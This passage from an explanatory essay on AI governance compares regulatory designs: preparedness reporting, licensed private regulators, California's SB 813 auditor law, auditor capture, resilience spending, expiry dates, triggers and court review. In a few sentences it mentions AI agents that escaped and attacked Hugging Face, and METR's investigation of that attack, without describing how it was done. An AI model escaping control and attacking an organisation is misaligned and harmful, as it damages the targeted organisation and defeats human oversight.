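The reporting duty would be light. Winter and Bullock estimate that the version proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The protection for employees would fill a gap in California's SB 53, whose extra protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks. A programmer elsewhere in the company who noticed the same danger might not qualify.

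The plan mainly addresses ignorance. It also leaves fewer bad rules to repeal, because it postpones the rules most likely to go wrong. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

But a government can learn that a danger is real and still do nothing. In the earlier example about the value of information, knowing the true risk raised a one-year pause's average gain from 0.14 points to 0.45. That assumed the government would always act on bad news. If lobbying or elections blocked action more than about seven times in ten, the government would have done better to pause straight away.

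Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on their plan. They argue that, given what is at stake, even a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth paying for. But Wolf warned about agencies with unlimited budgets and no measure of success, and the staff of this one might end up like the postmasters whose pay depended on how many trucks they had. Legislators could reduce this danger by giving the agency tasks they can check, such as testing every new frontier model within a fixed number of weeks.

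The plan also tries to limit abuse of power by leaving out broad emergency powers. The paper cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials seemed to misuse powers that a government might need in a real emergency. An agency that is only good at testing models has fewer ways to hurt people than one with such powers. Winter and Bullock also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. That may be hard to achieve, since the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over limits the company had placed on its model.

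### Private regulators with a public licence

Private companies can hire better-paid experts than a government can, and may adopt new technology faster. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would use them to do the regulating. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder whose speech David Sacks attacked. They think governments cannot turn laws into technical requirements fast enough, while industry bodies that write their own standards answer to no voters. Their solution divides the work:

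1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate at which a bank's AI approves fraudulent payments.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve that result.
3. Each bank must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulators write the detailed rules, monitor their clients and penalise violations.
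5. The government audits the regulators to make sure they achieve the result.

Judging regulators by their results should work well for fraud, because a bank handles enough payments to show within months whether its regulator is any good. It would work much worse for catastrophes. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 0.1 percent a year, and a bad one allows 1 percent. After ten years, the bad regulator still has about a 90 percent chance of a perfect record. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge it was trying to do without. Counting small incidents would help, but a regulator whose clients report few incidents may be bad at finding them. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't think regulatory markets suit every circumstance.

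Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version of the proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and each body would audit the developers that chose to join it once a year. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users do with their models, unless they failed to meet the standards or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. They would remain liable for what their own systems did during tests, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI.

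Ball compares AI to the telephone. If a swindler uses the phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also distrusts lawsuits as a way to set safety standards, because judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI and only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored misconduct, and all its clients would lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and it becomes harder to use as a certifier grows. If one certifier covered every leading developer, officials might not dare to revoke its licence.

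The reward also limits how much safety a certifier can demand. Suppose the $5 trillion accident in the earlier example would result from a user's misuse. Without a certificate, the company's best choice is basic testing, which costs it $7 billion in all, including $5 billion in expected liability. It won't pay more than $7 billion to meet a certifier's standard, so it will refuse full containment, which costs $12 billion, even though that is best for society. If the certifier requires only basic testing, the company will join, but the accident will be as likely as before and the victims will have lost their right to sue.

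Ball also expects a certificate to help developers sell to cautious corporate customers, which might make up the missing $5 billion. Hadfield and Clark avoid the problem by making their scheme compulsory, but this gives officials more power, because developers must then satisfy a government-approved regulator. Winter and Bullock point out that both schemes still need a capable and well-funded government office to supervise the private regulators.

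### What California and Illinois have enacted

California's SB 813 initially resembled Ball's proposal. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, as the source of the bill, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another early version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

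Governor Newsom signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The agency must also decide how to suspend organisations that mislead it, have conflicts of interest or let their cybersecurity lapse. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. If someone sues a developer, an audit done to an approved standard counts as evidence but does not decide the case.

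| | Regulatory markets | Ball's proposal | SB 813 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if the government chooses this form of regulation | No | No |
| What do they gain? | They meet a legal duty | Protection from lawsuits over users' misuse | Evidence they can use in court |
| Who sets the standards? | Government sets the result, private regulators the methods | Private bodies | Auditors propose methods, and the state decides who qualifies |
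| Who chooses the private body? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Dropping the legal shield was good for victims, but it removed the main reason for a developer to take part. Reckless developers can ignore the new organisations, though those that already want outside checks may still use them. The law also gives companies an early chance to influence the standards, because the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

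A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The agency that will run the registry estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Illinois has its own audit law, SB 315, so a developer could have to pay for two audits of the same model if the states' requirements differ. To limit such duplication, SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that a company prepared for similar requirements.

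### Would developers capture the auditors they pay?

SB 813 requires auditors to be independent of the developers they audit. Developers may pay them market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor next time, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies such as Moody's graded bonds for risk, and the bank selling a bond chose and paid the agency. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of those it had given the top grade in 2006.

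The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. And the government let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so banks wanted high ratings whether or not anyone believed them. Ball's certificates could have the same effect, since a developer would want the legal protection even from a certifier that nobody trusted. SB 813 carries less of this risk because its audits have so little legal weight.

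AI auditors may depend on their clients even more than the rating agencies did. An auditor with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. It may also be unable to do the work without a developer's help. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. One of the tools was a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but the next developer to be investigated may provide less help.

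Other ways of hiring auditors work better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The economists reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that their factories polluted less.

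A state could copy this by making frontier developers pay into a common fund and assigning auditors at random. Officials would then have little chance to favour anyone. But few people can audit a frontier model, and many of those who can have worked for a developer or hope to.

### Protecting the hospitals instead

Governments could also make it harder for anyone to do harm with AI, whichever model they use. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

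Their main objection to keeping dangerous models from the public is that the restrictions would soon fail, because they expect models that anyone can download to catch up with the best restricted ones within months. The government would then need wider powers to keep the restrictions working, such as control over which research people may publish. In an earlier dispute, American officials restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

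Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want experts to use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems at hospitals, schools and power grids, and they would reward people who report flaws. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

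Measures such as paying for a hospital's software updates require officials to know less about AI than licensing does, because a repaired flaw protects the hospital against every model that might exploit it. They also give officials less power to abuse, since an official cannot use the payment to decide what a chatbot may say.

The drawback is that somebody has to protect a great many targets. In the earlier hospital example, the developer could test its model for $10 million. Repairing the systems of 5,000 hospitals, at an invented $200,000 each, would cost $1 billion. Testing is much cheaper while only a few companies have such a model, but it can't stop a criminal from using an equally capable one that somebody else has published. The two methods work well together because a few months' delay gives hospitals time to make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government tests before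 release could help in this way.

Their distinction between resilience and restriction is less clear than they suggest. A duty to screen DNA orders also restricts companies that have harmed nobody, though it may do the public much less harm than a ban on a useful model. Their essay is also mostly about misuse. Better computer security would help against escaped agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but perhaps not against a system that finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

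They admit that governments have neglected resilience too, and call the record "underwhelming". Resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. It therefore relies heavily on the competence that critics say governments lack. But its failures usually do less damage. A wasted repair grant costs money but leaves the hospital no easier to attack, so the chance of backfire in the formula for weighing a rule is small.

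### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it. It addresses the complaint that governments rarely repeal their mistakes. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, as Winter and Bullock note, so people who need a new law usually won't get one. With an expiry date, the people who need a new law are those who want to keep a rule, rather than those who want to repeal it.

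An expiry date can end a useful rule or fail to end a harmful one. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and it did not renew the ban when it expired in 2004. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005, but after a short extension, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. People disagree about which of these laws deserved to survive. Expiry dates also give companies a new chance to lobby at every renewal, and a developer may put off expensive changes if it expects the rule to lapse.

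A decision not to regulate can also have an expiry date, but a date ten years away gives little protection against a danger that may arrive in five. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because it would have blocked state rules without putting any federal rules in their place.

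### Triggers

A trigger keeps a rule inactive until a measurement crosses a set threshold. In principle, this avoids regulating weak models too early and strong ones too late. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), from the British international affairs think tank Chatham House, recommends that governments define such conditions before a crisis and keep the resulting decisions accountable to voters. The Commerce Department had not announced any such condition when it acted against Fable 5.

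The measurement that decides which models a rule covers can go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Less than six months after the California legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, which is faster than passing a new law but gives companies another decision to influence. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because developers now change their models almost every week.

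Tests also make mistakes. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a test detects 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so if every flagged model were banned, nearly three-quarters of the bans would be mistakes. It makes more sense to delay a flagged model briefly for a closer test, and to ban it only if that test confirms the danger. This would still miss the two dangerous models that the first test failed to flag.

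### Court review

Judges can stop officials from abusing their powers, but slowly. One judge suspended part of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic within weeks, but the two courts' main rulings took about six months. The government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after less than three weeks, before any court had ruled on it. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, and few know much about AI.

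Courts also correct over-regulation more readily than under-regulation. A company that loses a licence can sue, but the people whom an unlicensed model might harm usually can't, because they don't know that they are the ones at risk. The US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action. There are exceptions, such as the court's 2007 ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency had to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

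Legislatures could combine court review with an expiry date. An emergency order against a model might lapse after ten days unless officials showed their evidence to a judge, in private if necessary. This would let the government act within hours while making it harder to use the power as a punishment. It would not help if the judge believed weak evidence or rejected a sound warning that officials couldn't yet prove.

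### If there is little time to learn

Most of these designs assume that governments will have several years to learn from experience. California does not have to publish its criteria for verification organisations until January 2028, and each organisation's first annual report will come at least a year after the state approves that organisation. Regulatory markets need a record long enough to show which regulators are good. An expiry date helps only if people have learned something about the rule before it comes up for renewal.

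The case for waiting is weaker if dangerous systems may arrive sooner. In the example about the value of information, suppose the government has an even chance of learning the true risk in time, and an even chance of acting if the news is bad. Its average gain from waiting falls to 0.11 points, less than the 0.14 it would gain by pausing at once. The numbers are invented, but they show that waiting for more information can be worse than pausing early with poor information.

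Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. They say substantive regulation could be both necessary and politically inevitable if transformative AI is about to arrive and serious dangers are appearing. A government with little time would have to rely on the measures that work soonest, such as incident reports, whistleblower protections and tests by the experts it already employs. If those revealed a grave danger, it would have to impose a blunt rule based on incomplete evidence or leave the decision to the companies.

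Governments can draft rules for an emergency halt in advance. Chatham House suggests preparing treaties and limits on unacceptable risks that countries could adopt quickly in a crisis. A legislature could debate now what evidence would justify a halt, how soon it would expire, and which court would review it. Officials might still use the power badly, but they would have less freedom to set its limits themselves during the emergency.
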